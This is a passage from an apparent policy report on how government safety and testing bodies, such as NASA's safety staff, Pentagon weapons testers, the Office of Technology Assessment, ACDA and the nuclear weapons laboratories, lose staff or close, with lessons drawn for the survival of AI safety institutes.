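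The Board found that safety had been losing out to cost and schedule. It recommended an independent technical authority, meaning experts who can refuse approval on safety grounds and do not answer to the manager responsible for cost and schedule. Another member, Stephen Turcotte, said in Warwick's report, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins." The Board also had no confidence that renewed vigilance alone could keep the Shuttle safe for more than a few years, because NASA's history gave good reason to expect that the care people took after an accident would fade.

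Columbia is weaker evidence than Challenger for the effect of staff cuts. Foam had been coming off the tank since the first Shuttle flight in 1981, well before the cuts of the 1990s, and each safe landing made it easier to treat the damage as a maintenance problem. Tighter budgets may have strengthened this existing habit.

### Pentagon testing after the Cold War

Weapons provide better evidence than spacecraft, because the Pentagon buys many of them and tests nearly all. Developmental testing happens while engineers are still designing a weapon, to find and fix faults. Operational testing comes later, when ordinary troops use the weapon in realistic conditions. Testers then judge whether it is effective (it does its job) and suitable (mostly, that troops can keep it running).

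Congress ordered cuts to the Pentagon's acquisition workforce, which includes developmental testers, in every defence authorisation act from fiscal 1996 to fiscal 1999. By the mid-2000s so many weapons were failing operational tests that the Pentagon asked its outside advisers, the Defense Science Board, to find out why. The board found that about half of the programmes that had completed their first full operational test since 2000 were not effective, not suitable, or both (Defense Science Board, 2008). Suitability was the bigger problem, with as many as 80% of some types of system failing on it (DiPetto, 2008, *Implementing the 2007 Developmental Test & Evaluation Defense Science Board Results*).

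The Army's testing command lost 45% of its staff during the 1990s. According to the Defense Science Board's figures, it had made up some of the loss by 2007, but with a different kind of worker.

| Army developmental testing | 1991 | 2007 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers | 1,836 | 61 | −97% |
| Government civilians | 5,610 | 3,076 | −45% |
| Contractors | 3,072 | 4,599 | +50% |
| Total | 10,518 | 7,736 | −26% |

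The total fell by about a quarter, but the number employed by the government fell by 58%. The Board argued that contractors could add to a civilian workforce but not replace it, because they come and go with the workload and take their knowledge of past tests with them. The soldiers were also valuable because they had trained as testers and had recent experience in the field, so they could tell engineers early how troops would really use a weapon.

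The whole Army shrank after the Cold War, so part of this loss was ordinary contraction. The Air Force offers a clearer comparison because its figures include testing's share of spending. Its total testing workforce fell by only about 15% from 1992, but developmental testing's share of its research and development money fell by about a quarter, from about 9.8% in 1996 to 7.3% in 2005. Testing was competing for that money with the projects it was supposed to test. The number of test reports fell from about 200 a year in the 1980s to about 50 a year from the mid-1990s.

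The cuts did their damage partly by leading most of the Pentagon to abandon a method called reliability growth in the second half of the 1990s. Engineers using this method test a system from the start of development, record each failure, correct its cause and test again, so that the average time between failures rises. Programmes that used it between 1980 and 1988 quadrupled that time on average. One purchasing centre had 50 reliability engineers in 1997 to write reliability requirements into contracts and check progress against them, but only five in 2007. At another centre, the first contract for a major weapon contained no suitability requirements, and the weapon's software crashed so often in the operational test that the testers gave up.

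Cutting testers probably cost more than it saved. Operating and maintaining a weapon accounts for two-thirds or more of its lifetime cost, and Army studies tied almost 90% of the cost of keeping systems in service to reliability. The V-22, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter, needed five more years of development and over $1 billion to fix its suitability problems. But the costs of poor reliability come years later and fall on a different budget, so the official who saves money on testers seldom has to pay them.

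The Board put only part of the blame on missing testers. It said that no amount of testing could make up for a poor reliability plan, and it also pointed to the growth of software, the loss of experienced managers and a reform drive that had discarded many military standards. Reviews before operational tests usually identified the main shortcomings. The officials in charge knew the risk but rarely delayed the test, because they were short of money or in a hurry to get equipment to troops. Most Navy and Air Force aircraft programmes had kept reliability growth testing, but many of those still had high failure rates.

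The Navy is a useful comparison because it cut its developmental testers by only 10% and kept doing the work itself. In 264 operational test events between fiscal 1999 and 2007, an average of 85.6% of its programmes were effective and 67.4% were suitable. Between 53% and 67% were both, depending on how much the two kinds of failure overlapped. That is somewhat better than the rate of about half for the Pentagon as a whole, as one would expect if testers matter, but the advantage is small, and the two figures cover slightly different periods and count different things.

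### What the 2009 reform repaired

The Pentagon's central staff had two testing offices, which fared differently in the 1990s. Congress had created the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) by law in 1983, so only a new law could end the office, and its director reported directly to the defense secretary. The developmental testing office had no comparable protection. In 1999 the Pentagon broke it up, moved many of its functions to DOT&E and eliminated some of the remaining jobs to meet a staff cut that Congress had ordered. It moved what was left further down the hierarchy, and did so again in 2002. By 2008 the Defense Science Board found no central office with the authority or staff to oversee developmental testing.

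Charles Adolph, who chaired the Board's task force, testified on 3 March 2009 at a Senate hearing on a bill that became law that May as the Weapon Systems Acquisition Reform Act (U.S. Senate, *Acquisition of Major Weapons Systems by the Department of Defense*, 2009). The act restored the Pentagon's post of director of developmental testing and made it a legal requirement.

It takes longer to rebuild an agency's workforce than to create a post by law. In 2011, GAO was still recommending that the Pentagon determine what resources the new office needed and report how budget cuts were affecting the armed services' support for weapons programmes. Fifteen years after the reform, a review ordered by Congress (Defense Science Board, 2024) still listed a trained test workforce among the Pentagon's needs.

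### The 2025 cut to the operational test office

DOT&E had more responsibilities at the end of the 1990s than at the start. On 27 May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered its reorganisation. In his memorandum, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), he justified the change by citing "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" within the office. He expected to save $300 million a year and cut "bureaucratic overhead", according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026).

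The office had 126 authorised civilian posts, of which 106 were filled, and Hegseth's order left it with 30. The office regained some posts over the following months. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) gives figures for the units that remained. The rest of the original 126 posts were probably in the two directorates that the reorganisation abolished.

| Civilian posts | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
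|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The cyber unit almost recovered, the space unit regained more than half of its posts, and the land weapons unit kept about a quarter of its staff. The office also cut the number of weapons programmes it oversaw from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. Some of the dropped programmes had finished testing, merged or been cancelled, and the office decided it no longer needed to oversee others. Even so, the load rose from about two programmes per civilian post to almost four. Staff told GAO that they had more programmes than before, programmes in fields they did not know, or both.

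The office lost more than staff. The order ended its support from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit contractor that held its test data, and staff went without proper access to the data for about two months. The order also abolished deputy director posts whose holders had roughly the standing of a two-star general when dealing with the armed services. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that by February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 efforts on the Pentagon's fast route for buying weapons, which skips many of the usual steps.

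Falling budgets do not explain this cut. The administration's fiscal 2026 request for regular defence spending lagged behind inflation, but the real-terms cut was nowhere near three-quarters. For fiscal 2027, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends $1.07 trillion and describes the regular part as the largest ever in real terms. It lists China first among the threats that justify the money. Hegseth's own reason was speed, which he described in November 2025 as "speed to delivery is now our organizing principle". Race-driven urgency can evidently eliminate testers' jobs as well as protect them, since a government that wants weapons sooner may see testing as a cause of delay.

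The office was partly protected because it was established by law. Hegseth did not abolish it, and by attacking its "non-statutory" functions he implied that he had to keep the duties set by law. But the law did not specify how many people should carry them out. Congress responded in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which requires the secretary to request enough money for the director to do the job. Lawmakers also told the office to report within 60 days on how the reorganisation had affected testing. It had not reported by May 2026, and in June it was still analysing its workforce and workload.

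By the end of July the office had removed all its annual reports from its public website. In August Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, demanded an explanation, as Terrill (2026) describes in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*. In their letter, published by Senator Warren's office (2026), they argue that Congress always meant the public to see these reports. But the passage of law they quote only requires the director to send Congress an unclassified version whenever the main report is restricted, and it doesn't mention a website.

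Critics expect serious harm. Greg Zacharias, the office's former chief scientist, estimated that the cuts would affect "maybe 250 testers" and predicted that the office would fail at its mission, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*. The evidence so far shows that the risk has increased, but there is no known case of a weapon reaching troops with a fault the office would otherwise have caught, though such a fault might take years to appear.

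### How much of the damage came from staff cuts

Safety and testing staff seem easier to cut than the work they check. Marshall's safety staff shrank as Shuttle flights increased, the Air Force gave testing a smaller share of its research money, and Hegseth cut DOT&E much more deeply than the list of programmes it oversaw. The Navy's small cut shows that managers can choose otherwise.

It is harder to show that the cuts caused the failures. All of these investigations except GAO's review of the 2025 cut began after something had gone wrong. Governments rarely appoint a commission to study an agency that dismissed half its inspectors and had no accident, so these cases can't be used to estimate how often such a cut ends badly. NASA flew 87 Shuttle missions between Challenger and Columbia without losing a crew, many of them after the budget had started to fall, so for most of that time the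 cuts would have appeared to do no harm.

In several cases, people also knew about the danger and went ahead. Thiokol's engineers had warned about the cold, and Pentagon officials sent weapons they knew had faults into operational tests. More testers would have produced more warnings for the same managers to override. This is why both Shuttle inquiries recommended changing who safety staff reported to, as well as how many there were. Still, somebody has to find a problem before anyone can act on it. The O-ring trend sat in NASA's files for two years because the safety staff, whose job included spotting such trends, never compared the numbers.

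Testing capacity depends on workload as much as on staff numbers. The Pentagon lost developmental testers just as its weapons came to depend on far more software, so each remaining tester had a harder job. An AI safety body could fall behind without losing any staff if companies released models faster or if each model took longer to test. The decline would be visible only in how many new models it tested before release and how thoroughly, not in its budget or headcount.

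## How public bodies are closed or merged after a threat recedes

NASA and the Pentagon's operational test office lost much of their staff but stayed open. Other public bodies have closed or merged into larger ones, and researchers' estimates of how often this happens vary widely.

### Two counts of dead agencies

The American political scientist Herbert Kaufman found in *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976) that government agencies rarely disappeared. He compared the agencies inside the US executive departments in 1923 with those in 1973. About 15% of the 1923 agencies had disappeared. Of the 421 agencies he examined in all, 27 had disappeared.

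In *The Politics of Agency Termination*, Lewis (2002) found that 251 of the 426 US federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997 had ended by the close of 1997. He tracked them using the *United States Government Manual*, the federal government's directory. The paper gives the share that ended as 62%, but 251 out of 426 is 59%, the figure reported in The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*.

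Kaufman counted only agencies that existed in one of two years, so he would have missed a short-lived agency that opened in 1930 and closed in 1940. He also left out agencies outside the executive departments, which may be easier to close. Some of his 1923 agencies were already old and had survived whatever dangers new agencies face. Lewis followed each agency from its first year, so his figures are the better guide to a body founded in 2023, while Kaufman's are more useful for long-established bureaus.

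Lewis counted an agency as ended if it disappeared with all its functions, or if its name, location and functions all changed. He did not count a new name alone, or the move of a whole agency to another department. By this test, the American AI centre's name changes would probably not be closures, because it remained part of NIST each time.

### Turning the counts into a yearly risk

The two studies are easier to compare as hazard rates. A hazard rate is the chance that a body still in existence will close in a given year. Lewis's data cover 6,550 agency-years, where one agency existing for one year is one agency-year. Dividing the closures by the agency-years gives the average hazard:

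h = 251 / 6,550 ≈ 0.038, or 3.8% a year

If the hazard is the same every year, an agency has a chance of 1 − h of getting through its first year. To last two years it has to do this twice, so its chance is (1 − h) × (1 − h). The chance of lasting t years is

S(t) = (1 − h)^t

With Lewis's figure, this gives

S(10) = 0.962^10 ≈ 0.68

S(20) = 0.962^20 ≈ 0.46

S(50) = 0.962^50 ≈ 0.14

About two-thirds of new agencies would survive ten years, and half would be gone after about 18. Kaufman's figure of 15% of agencies lost over 50 years implies a hazard of only about 0.3% a year, less than a tenth of the hazard implied by those survival rates.

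The hazard differed greatly between years. Lewis found that it was about 67% higher when the president came from a different party than the one in office at the agency's creation. It was about twice as high when one party held both Congress and the White House, since an agency's defenders were then less likely to control either. It more than tripled when control of the whole government had passed from one party to the other.

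At the average termination risk of 3.8% a year, an agency has an 86% chance of lasting a four-year presidential term. If that risk triples, the chance falls to 61%. These figures are a rough illustration, because the 3.8% average already includes some of the higher-risk years.

Lewis compared war with peace but did not test what happens when a threat recedes. The hazard was more than twice as high during the Korean, Vietnam and Gulf wars as in peacetime, which he attributes to presidents rearranging the government to mobilise. However, these were shooting wars, and the rivalry with the Soviet Union continued through most of the peacetime years in his data, so the comparison cannot show what effect the end of that rivalry had.

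### Why the risk changes with age

The formula assumes that a two-year-old agency and a forty-year-old one face the same risk, which few researchers believe. Anthony Downs argued in 1967 that older agencies are safer because they have had time to build ties with the groups they serve. One could also argue that younger agencies are safer, because the politicians who created them are more likely to still be in power to protect them.

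Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, proposed that the risk first rises and then falls. Politicians who create an agency do not know how often it will fail at its job or act against their wishes. They learn mostly from visible failures, which are rare. Carpenter and Lewis treat these failures as a Poisson process, the standard mathematical model of rare, independent events. If an agency averages φ failures a year, the chance of exactly k failures in t years is

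P(k) = e^(−φt) (φt)^k / k!

and the chance of none at all is e^(−φt).

Suppose a bad agency has a visible failure every five years on average (φ = 0.2) and a good one every twenty (φ = 0.05). The chance of a clean record after two years is 67% for the bad agency and 90% for the good one, so a politician can hardly tell them apart. After ten years the chances are 14% and 61%, so a clean record is much stronger evidence that the agency is good.

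Closing an agency is expensive and almost impossible to reverse, so a sensible politician waits until it has done much more damage than an average agency would have done by the same age. In Carpenter and Lewis's model, that extra damage has to exceed the cost of closure, because closure ends the chance to learn more about the agency. Hardly any agency can do so much damage in its first months, so the chance that a surviving agency is closed starts near zero. It rises as politicians identify the worst agencies and falls once most of those have gone.

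To test this, Carpenter and Lewis reanalysed Lewis's data without the agencies that were meant to be temporary, which left 398. The hazard did rise and then fall, even after they allowed for changes in which party was in power. The timing of the peak is uncertain. It comes at about five years in their simplest graph and between five and twelve in their fitted curves. Their conclusion gives twelve as the best estimate, although the abstract gives five.

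The evidence for the later fall in risk is stronger than the evidence for the early rise. In separate estimates for each year, the risk was about equally high in the second and fifth years, and the difference between the first and fifth years was only weakly significant. A new agency may therefore have little more than a year of relative safety.

The British and American AI bodies both date from 2023, so if they follow this pattern, they are in or approaching the years when they are most at risk. The American centre will be about five years old when the next president takes office in January 2029, which is long enough to have made enemies but perhaps not to have become indispensable.

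Carpenter and Lewis also found that agencies were less likely to be closed when the federal deficit was large. Closing an agency costs money at first, although politicians usually defend closures as a way to save it. Departing staff need severance pay, other agencies have to take over duties that the law still requires, and the agency's supporters may want compensation. When Republicans tried to abolish the Department of Energy in the 1990s, its secretary, Hazel O'Leary, told Congress that dismantling it would bring "little if any long term savings".

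The finding is not very secure, because the effect shrank when Carpenter and Lewis controlled for the number of new agencies created each year, and was no longer significant in one of their three models. But it fits what happened to NASA after Apollo. A government short of money may find it easier to shrink an agency than to close it.

### What lengthens an agency's life

Lewis's 2002 study found that American agencies created by statute were about half as likely to end in a given year as those created by the executive branch alone. Congress has to pass a law to abolish a statutory agency, whereas a president or department head can often undo an executive order without anyone else's approval. Bills to put the American AI centre into law would give it this protection.

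*The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management* (Lewis, 2004) describes other ways Congress shields agencies from the president. Congress can let them bypass normal review by the Office of Management and Budget, the successor to the Bureau of the Budget that cut so many of NASA's requests. It can also give agency heads fixed terms, so a new president cannot simply replace them, or require a commission's members to come from both parties.

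Lewis estimated how likely agencies with and without some of these features were to last fifty years. He also estimated the effect of being a regulator, which is a type of work rather than a protection.

| Feature | Chance of lasting 50 years with it | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Outside normal White House budget review | almost 60% | 20% |
| Regulates an activity | 48% | 25% |
| Leaders have fixed terms | 35% | 25% |

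Creation by statute raised an agency's chance of survival by 20 to 30 percentage points, and a rule on party balance more than doubled it. But commissions without such protections were less likely to survive than agencies with a single head. Lewis suggests that commissions may be easier targets because they have a reputation for being slow and inefficient.

These are predictions from a statistical model. Lewis's data cover 1946 to 1997, so he could have followed only the oldest agencies for fifty years. The evidence for some of the protections also comes from few cases. For much of the period, presidents could reorganise agencies through plans that took effect unless Congress objected, and Congress exempted certain agencies from this power. Lewis found that the exemption had a very large protective effect, but only one exempt agency in his data ever ended, so the size of that effect is hard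 to trust.

Some protections, such as a statute, may make an agency harder to close. Protections may also keep an agency's policies closer to what Congress wants, which gives Congress less reason to close it. Lewis favours this second explanation, partly because agencies with fixed terms and party balance lasted longer even though these features create no legal obstacle to abolition. However, he had no direct measure of agencies' policies. Congress may also give the strongest protection to the agencies it values most, and those might have lasted without it. Lewis compared agencies with similar work that began under similar political conditions, which reduces this problem but can't remove it.

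### British bodies under ministers

A British government with a parliamentary majority can change the law much more easily than an American president can, so one might expect each new government to abolish the bodies its opponents created.

Greasley and Hanretty (2014), in *Credibility and Agency Termination Under Parliamentarism*, studied 723 British public bodies that worked at arm's length from ministers between 1985 and 2008. Of these, 420 ended over 5,713 agency-years, an average termination rate of about 7.4% a year. At that rate, half would disappear within about nine years. The rate is nearly twice Lewis's, but Lewis excluded advisory bodies, many of them small, which accounted for nearly half the British agency-years.

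Risk varied with the kind of work a body did. In a given year, a regulator faced about half the risk of a body that represented consumers or other groups. Greasley and Hanretty's explanation is that abolishing a regulator makes companies less confident that the rules will stay the same, and so less willing to invest. Expert advisory bodies faced about 24% less risk than representative bodies, but the evidence for this was weaker. AISI is not a regulator, so it probably can't count on the protection regulators have.

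Greasley and Hanretty found that a change in the government's political position had no effect on closures of public bodies. They suggest that parties may avoid closing bodies because they expect their opponents to retaliate later, or that the bodies adapt enough to satisfy a new government. However, right-wing governments closed more bodies at ordinary levels of public debt, regardless of who had created them.

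Individual ministers seem to matter more than parties. *The Politics of Agency Death*, by James, Petrovsky and colleagues, studied British executive agencies, which mainly deliver services and which Greasley and Hanretty had left out. Between 1989 and 2012, ministers tended to end agencies that previous ministers had created, especially those that attracted a lot of media attention. British ministers change jobs often, so an agency can lose the minister who backed it even without an election.

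Agencies that missed their performance targets were no more likely to close than those that met them, and the replacements performed no better than the agencies they replaced. If the same is true of AI testing bodies, good technical work will not protect one from a minister who wants to replace it. James and colleagues did find that agencies less dependent on the government's budget had some protection from closure.

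### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 to advise it on the technical and scientific effects of laws and government actions. The office belonged to Congress, and its governing board was split equally between the two parties. Its staff wrote long studies with help from panels of outside experts. By Lewis's figures, OTA should have been unusually durable because it had a founding statute and the White House did not review its budget in the normal way.

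Republicans won control of Congress in the 1994 elections after promising to cut government. Their leaders defended closing the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) as a way to reduce what Congress spent on itself. Carpenter and Lewis report that many Republicans also resented OTA's work on subjects they thought lay outside its original charter, such as health care. Democrats had overlooked this expansion while they held the majority. Other critics complained that OTA's studies took too long to inform votes, and that Congress could get similar advice from its other support agencies or from universities.

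OTA's defenders, who included some Republicans, replied that it cost very little compared with the programmes it examined. They also thought a Congress without its own technical experts would have to depend on lobbyists and the executive branch, both of which had interests in the outcome.

Congress stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1995, and it closed after 23 years, but Congress never repealed the law that created it. American programmes need both an authorization, the law that permits them, and an appropriation, a separate law that funds them. OTA lost only its appropriation. A statute can prevent a president acting alone from abolishing an agency, but it does not oblige a later Congress to fund it.

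No single organisation took over OTA's work. The Congressional Research Service kept answering members' questions, and GAO began producing technology assessments in the early 2000s. By then OTA's staff had dispersed, and Congress had lost specialists in particular technologies and a team experienced in running studies under bipartisan supervision. GAO had to build its own methods and staff, even though the legal authority for OTA had remained in place.

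The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) closed after a change of party in Congress, not because a threat had receded. Lewis found that a change of party is a common danger to agencies, but also that closures were rarer when different parties held Congress and the White House, as they did in 1995. A Democratic president did little to protect OTA because it worked for Congress.

### The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency

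The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA) is a closer parallel to an AI safety body whose support comes from a race, because much of its work came from the nuclear rivalry with the Soviet Union. Congress created it under President Kennedy, partly to give arms control an advocate outside the State Department and the military. ACDA advised the president, helped negotiate treaties and assessed whether other countries complied with them.

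The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA) lasted about seven years after the Soviet Union collapsed. Its most powerful opponent was Jesse Helms, the Republican chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, who wanted to move ACDA and two other foreign affairs agencies into the State Department. Supporters of the merger argued that the end of the Cold War had removed the need for a separate agency, that ACDA duplicated the department's work, and that American foreign policy needed a single chain of command.

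Opponents of the merger worried that the State Department might play down evidence that another government had broken a treaty, because it has to stay on good terms with other governments. ACDA's director could take such evidence to the president without first getting the diplomats to agree. They also pointed out that nuclear weapons had outlasted the Cold War, and that countries still had to negotiate and verify reductions.

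President Clinton's administration resisted the merger at first but gave way while it was seeking the Senate's approval for the Chemical Weapons Convention, which Helms opposed. In 1999 the State Department absorbed the functions of ACDA and the US Information Agency. The third agency on Helms's list, the Agency for International Development, stayed out of the merger, but Lewis notes that its critics were still trying to eliminate it in 2001.

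ACDA's specialists mostly moved to new bureaus in the State Department, under an official responsible for arms control and international security, so the government kept much more of ACDA's knowledge than Congress had kept of OTA's. The main loss was independence, since the people who checked treaties now had the same superiors as the diplomats. The department later merged some of these bureaus, and former officials complained that experienced specialists had left as a result.

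The end of the Cold War gave ACDA's opponents their best argument for closing the agency, but they also needed a powerful committee chairman and a president who wanted something from the Senate. An AI safety body might likewise survive for years after a race had lost its political force, until someone with other reasons to close it found that few people would object. The American AI centre is less independent than ACDA was, because it is part of the Commerce Department, which promotes American business.

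### Why closure is a poor measure of lost capacity

Lewis counted organisations that ended, but their work often continues elsewhere. The federal government ended four narcotics agencies when it created the Drug Enforcement Administration. It was strengthening drug enforcement, though the closures alone would look like a retreat.

Lewis counts the closures of the Bureau of Mines and the National Biological Service both as terminations, though the government lost far more capacity in the first case. In 1995 the new Republican Congress targeted three of the Interior Department's science agencies. It eliminated the Bureau of Mines, along with its staff and most of its functions. It also ended the National Biological Service as a separate agency, but most of that agency's people and work moved to the US Geological Survey, the third target, which survived.

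The statistics also miss losses at agencies that stay open, such as the staff cuts at NASA and the Pentagon's operational test office. Carpenter and Lewis acknowledge that budget cuts can leave an agency "effectively dead" while it still exists in law. They chose not to measure such cases, partly because they thought them rare and often followed by formal closure. That may be true of agencies that have stopped working altogether, but judging by the cases at NASA and the Pentagon, partial losses are much more common.

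Britain's Food Standards Agency lost part of its capacity in this way. The government set it up in 2000 after a decade of food scares, including salmonella in eggs and mad cow disease, had damaged public trust. After the 2010 election, newspapers reported that the new government was thinking of abolishing it. The agency survived and kept its responsibility for food safety, but ministers took back its work on labelling and authenticity (whether food is what the seller claims).

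A few years later, companies were found selling horse meat as beef in ready meals. Greasley and Hanretty report that the National Audit Office, which audits British government spending, and the chair of a parliamentary committee both linked the scandal to the 2010 changes. Their data end in 2008, but the agency would still have counted as a survivor in a longer series.

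## The yearly legal duty of the US nuclear weapons laboratories

The United States has three nuclear weapons laboratories. Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore design the parts of a warhead that produce the nuclear explosion, and Sandia engineers most of the rest. Soviet weapons had justified most of the laboratories' work, so the collapse of the Soviet Union in 1991 gave them more reason than most public bodies to fear closure. All three are still open, perhaps partly because the law requires their directors to report every year, whatever the political mood, on the condition of the nuclear weapons they are responsible for.

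### Weapons that nobody could test

In 1992 the US stopped testing nuclear weapons underground. A few years later Congress asked a group of experts, chaired by the retired admiral H. G. Chiles, how the laboratories and weapons plants could recruit and keep skilled staff. The Commission on Maintaining United States Nuclear Weapons Expertise (1999), or Chiles Commission, thought the end of testing was only part of the problem.

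Even during the Cold War, experts rarely saw a whole weapon work. The US attempted a complete test of a ballistic missile, from launch to nuclear detonation, only once, when a submarine fired a Polaris missile in the Pacific on 6 May 1962. Otherwise experts judged a weapon from partial tests, non-nuclear experiments and calculations. But a nuclear test could prove an expert wrong more decisively than any other evidence.

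The laboratories also had no new weapons to design, as the military had not asked for one since the Cold War ended. When the plants were still building warheads, they could replace a faulty type quickly, sometimes in large numbers, but by the 1990s the plants were shrinking. *The Reliable Replacement Warhead Program* (Medalia 2007) explains that most American warheads dated from the 1970s and 1980s and that the government was keeping them longer than it had planned. The laboratories now had to predict how old weapons would fail, early enough for a much smaller group of plants to repair them.

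The people best able to make those predictions were ageing too. More than 60% of the nuclear designers at Los Alamos and Livermore were between 50 and 65. A new designer needed at least five years working with an experienced one to become fully capable, so the laboratories could not wait until the older designers retired to hire replacements.

### What replaced the tests

Congress created the stockpile stewardship programme in the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 1994* (1993). Its two purposes, under the U.S. Code's *Stockpile Stewardship and Weapons Production* (2021), are to keep the stockpile safe and to preserve the country's "core intellectual and technical competencies" in nuclear weapons, from design to manufacturing.

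Plant workers first take weapons apart and look for parts that have changed with age. Scientists then study how the altered material behaves, add what they learn to a computer simulation of the weapon, and check the simulation against records of old nuclear tests. If the simulation reproduces the test results, they have some reason to trust its predictions about the aged weapon.

Experiments supply the measurements that the simulations need. In a hydrotest, scientists crush a mock-up of a warhead's core with ordinary explosives, which makes the metal flow like a liquid, and X-ray it. Large lasers briefly produce temperatures and pressures closer to those of a nuclear explosion. According to the U.S. Code's *Stockpile stewardship program*, the original law called for more of both kinds of experiment and for new buildings such as the National Ignition Facility, which houses a giant laser at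 Livermore. The law set aside $157.4 million for the programme in fiscal 1994.

In January 1996 the Department of Energy, which owns the laboratories, added a programme to refurbish old weapons so they would last another 20 to 30 years. Each new part makes a weapon slightly different from the one the laboratories tested, so engineers copy the original specifications as closely as they can.

### Who signs the yearly assessment

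President Clinton ordered the yearly assessment in August 1995, when he announced he would support a treaty banning all nuclear tests. The Nuclear Weapons Council, an organisation of the Energy and Defense departments, wrote the procedures in 1996, and President Bush continued the assessment in 2001. Congress made it law on 2 December 2002, according to the U.S. Code.

The directors of the three laboratories and the head of US Strategic Command, the military command that plans for nuclear war, have to assess and report on the safety, reliability and performance of each type of weapon. The commander also assesses its military effectiveness. The officials check whether each type still meets the standards it met when the laboratories first approved it. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2007) counted nine types.

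They must also report whether any weapon has a problem that only an underground nuclear test could resolve, a question that worried supporters of the test ban. If so, they must name the test and explain why nothing else would work. They must list tests that would be useful but not essential, and judge how ready the country is to carry them out.

The directors must include the findings of "red teams", groups of experts who challenge a laboratory's conclusions. Each laboratory's red team must include people from both other laboratories. The directors must also judge whether their scientific tools and the plants' manufacturing methods are good enough, and all four officials must report anything that makes an accurate judgement harder. A director whose laboratory has lost too many experts therefore has a formal way to report it.

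The current deadlines come from the U.S. Code's *Annual Assessments and Reports to the President and Congress*.

| Deadline | Who acts | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 December | Laboratory directors and the Strategic Command chief | Send their reports to the energy or defense secretary and the Nuclear Weapons Council |
| 1 February | Energy and defense secretaries | Send the reports, unchanged, to the president with their own conclusions |
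| 15 March | President | Forward everything to Congress |
| 30 March | Laboratory directors and the Strategic Command chief | Brief Congress's defence committees if the president has not forwarded the reports |

The secretaries can disagree with a director but cannot edit the director's report, and a president cannot keep its contents from Congress by withholding it. The public never sees the reports because the law requires them to be classified.

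GAO found that a full assessment cycle took about 14 months. Since a new assessment is due every year, staff must begin each one before finishing the last.

### When the cuts stopped

The laboratories and plants had been losing staff since the late 1980s. The Chiles Commission reported in early 1999 that the eight main sites had cut about 23% of their workforce since 1993, and that numbers had begun to stabilise only in 1996. Funding also appeared to have steadied by then. The stewardship plan assumed about $4.5 billion a year for ten years. This figure included maintenance and production, so it is not comparable with the $157.4 million of fiscal 1994, which was a small part of the weapons budget.

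Managers shrank the workforce mostly by offering early retirement and hiring very few people. From 1993 to 1996 the weapons divisions at Los Alamos hired about 115 scientists and engineers and lost more than 400. At Y-12, the Tennessee plant that makes uranium parts, the weapons programme hired 60 people while more than 1,200 left. Y-12's rate of about one hire for every twenty departures was lower than the rate at NASA's Marshall centre in its worst year after Apollo.

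These dates make it hard to credit the law. Congress instructed the Energy Department to preserve nuclear expertise in November 1993, but the losses continued for at least two more years. In December 1993, a federal safety board urged the department to keep access to people with weapons expertise. The department did not produce a plan for doing so until February 1996, according to its *Rec. 93-6 Maintaining Access to Nuclear Weapons Expertise*.

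The yearly assessment fits the timing better, since Clinton ordered it in 1995 and the workforce began to stabilise the next year. But Congress did not make it a legal duty until about six years after the cuts had ended. At most, the statute helped the laboratories keep their expertise after that. Even this is uncertain, because Bush, from the other party, had already chosen to continue Clinton's order.

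### Why a signature needs a staff

The yearly assessment has a date and names the officials responsible, so it is harder to neglect than a general instruction to preserve expertise, which could be broken without anyone being able to say when. A laboratory director who cannot judge a weapon must tell the president so in writing, or sign a statement that colleagues at the other laboratories may be able to show is wrong. Both options are unpleasant enough to give the director a strong reason to ask for experts and equipment, and a good argument to put to the people who set the budget.

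The assessment also gives the laboratories a reason to keep old data. The US cannot repeat its nuclear tests under the moratorium, so the records of those tests are the only direct evidence of how these weapons explode. In Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Foundation of stockpile confidence*, a staff member says that everything needed for the yearly letter is in the laboratory's archive. Because the director needs the archive every autumn, it is a much less obvious target for cuts in years when nuclear weapons get little political attention.

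The red teams strengthen this demand. Each laboratory must have experts from the other two check its work, so a government could not close one of the three without changing the law. The Chiles Commission wanted such checks because, once Los Alamos and Livermore could no longer settle disagreements with nuclear tests, detailed review by the rival laboratory became the main way to catch a mistake.

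Yearly reporting does not protect every organisation. The Pentagon's operational test office must also report to Congress each year, but Hegseth still cut most of its staff in 2025. The test office could shorten the list of programmes it oversaw, whereas the nuclear law covers every type of weapon in the stockpile, so the laboratories cannot leave some out in order to need fewer staff. Unlike the test office, the laboratory directors must also report on whether they have the means to do the job. A reporting duty will probably protect very little if an official can do less each year and still comply.

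The yearly assessment may give its readers little new information. Officials told GAO that if a weapon developed a fault serious enough to need a nuclear test, they would tell the president and Congress without waiting for the next report. The assessment's greater value may be that it makes the laboratories investigate smaller questions every year, while they still employ people who can answer them.

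A legislature would find it harder to write such a duty for an AI safety body, because the government owns its warheads but companies own their models. The official who signed the report would need a legal right to examine each model. Otherwise, the report could cover only the models that companies chose to share.

### The treaty and the laboratories' friends

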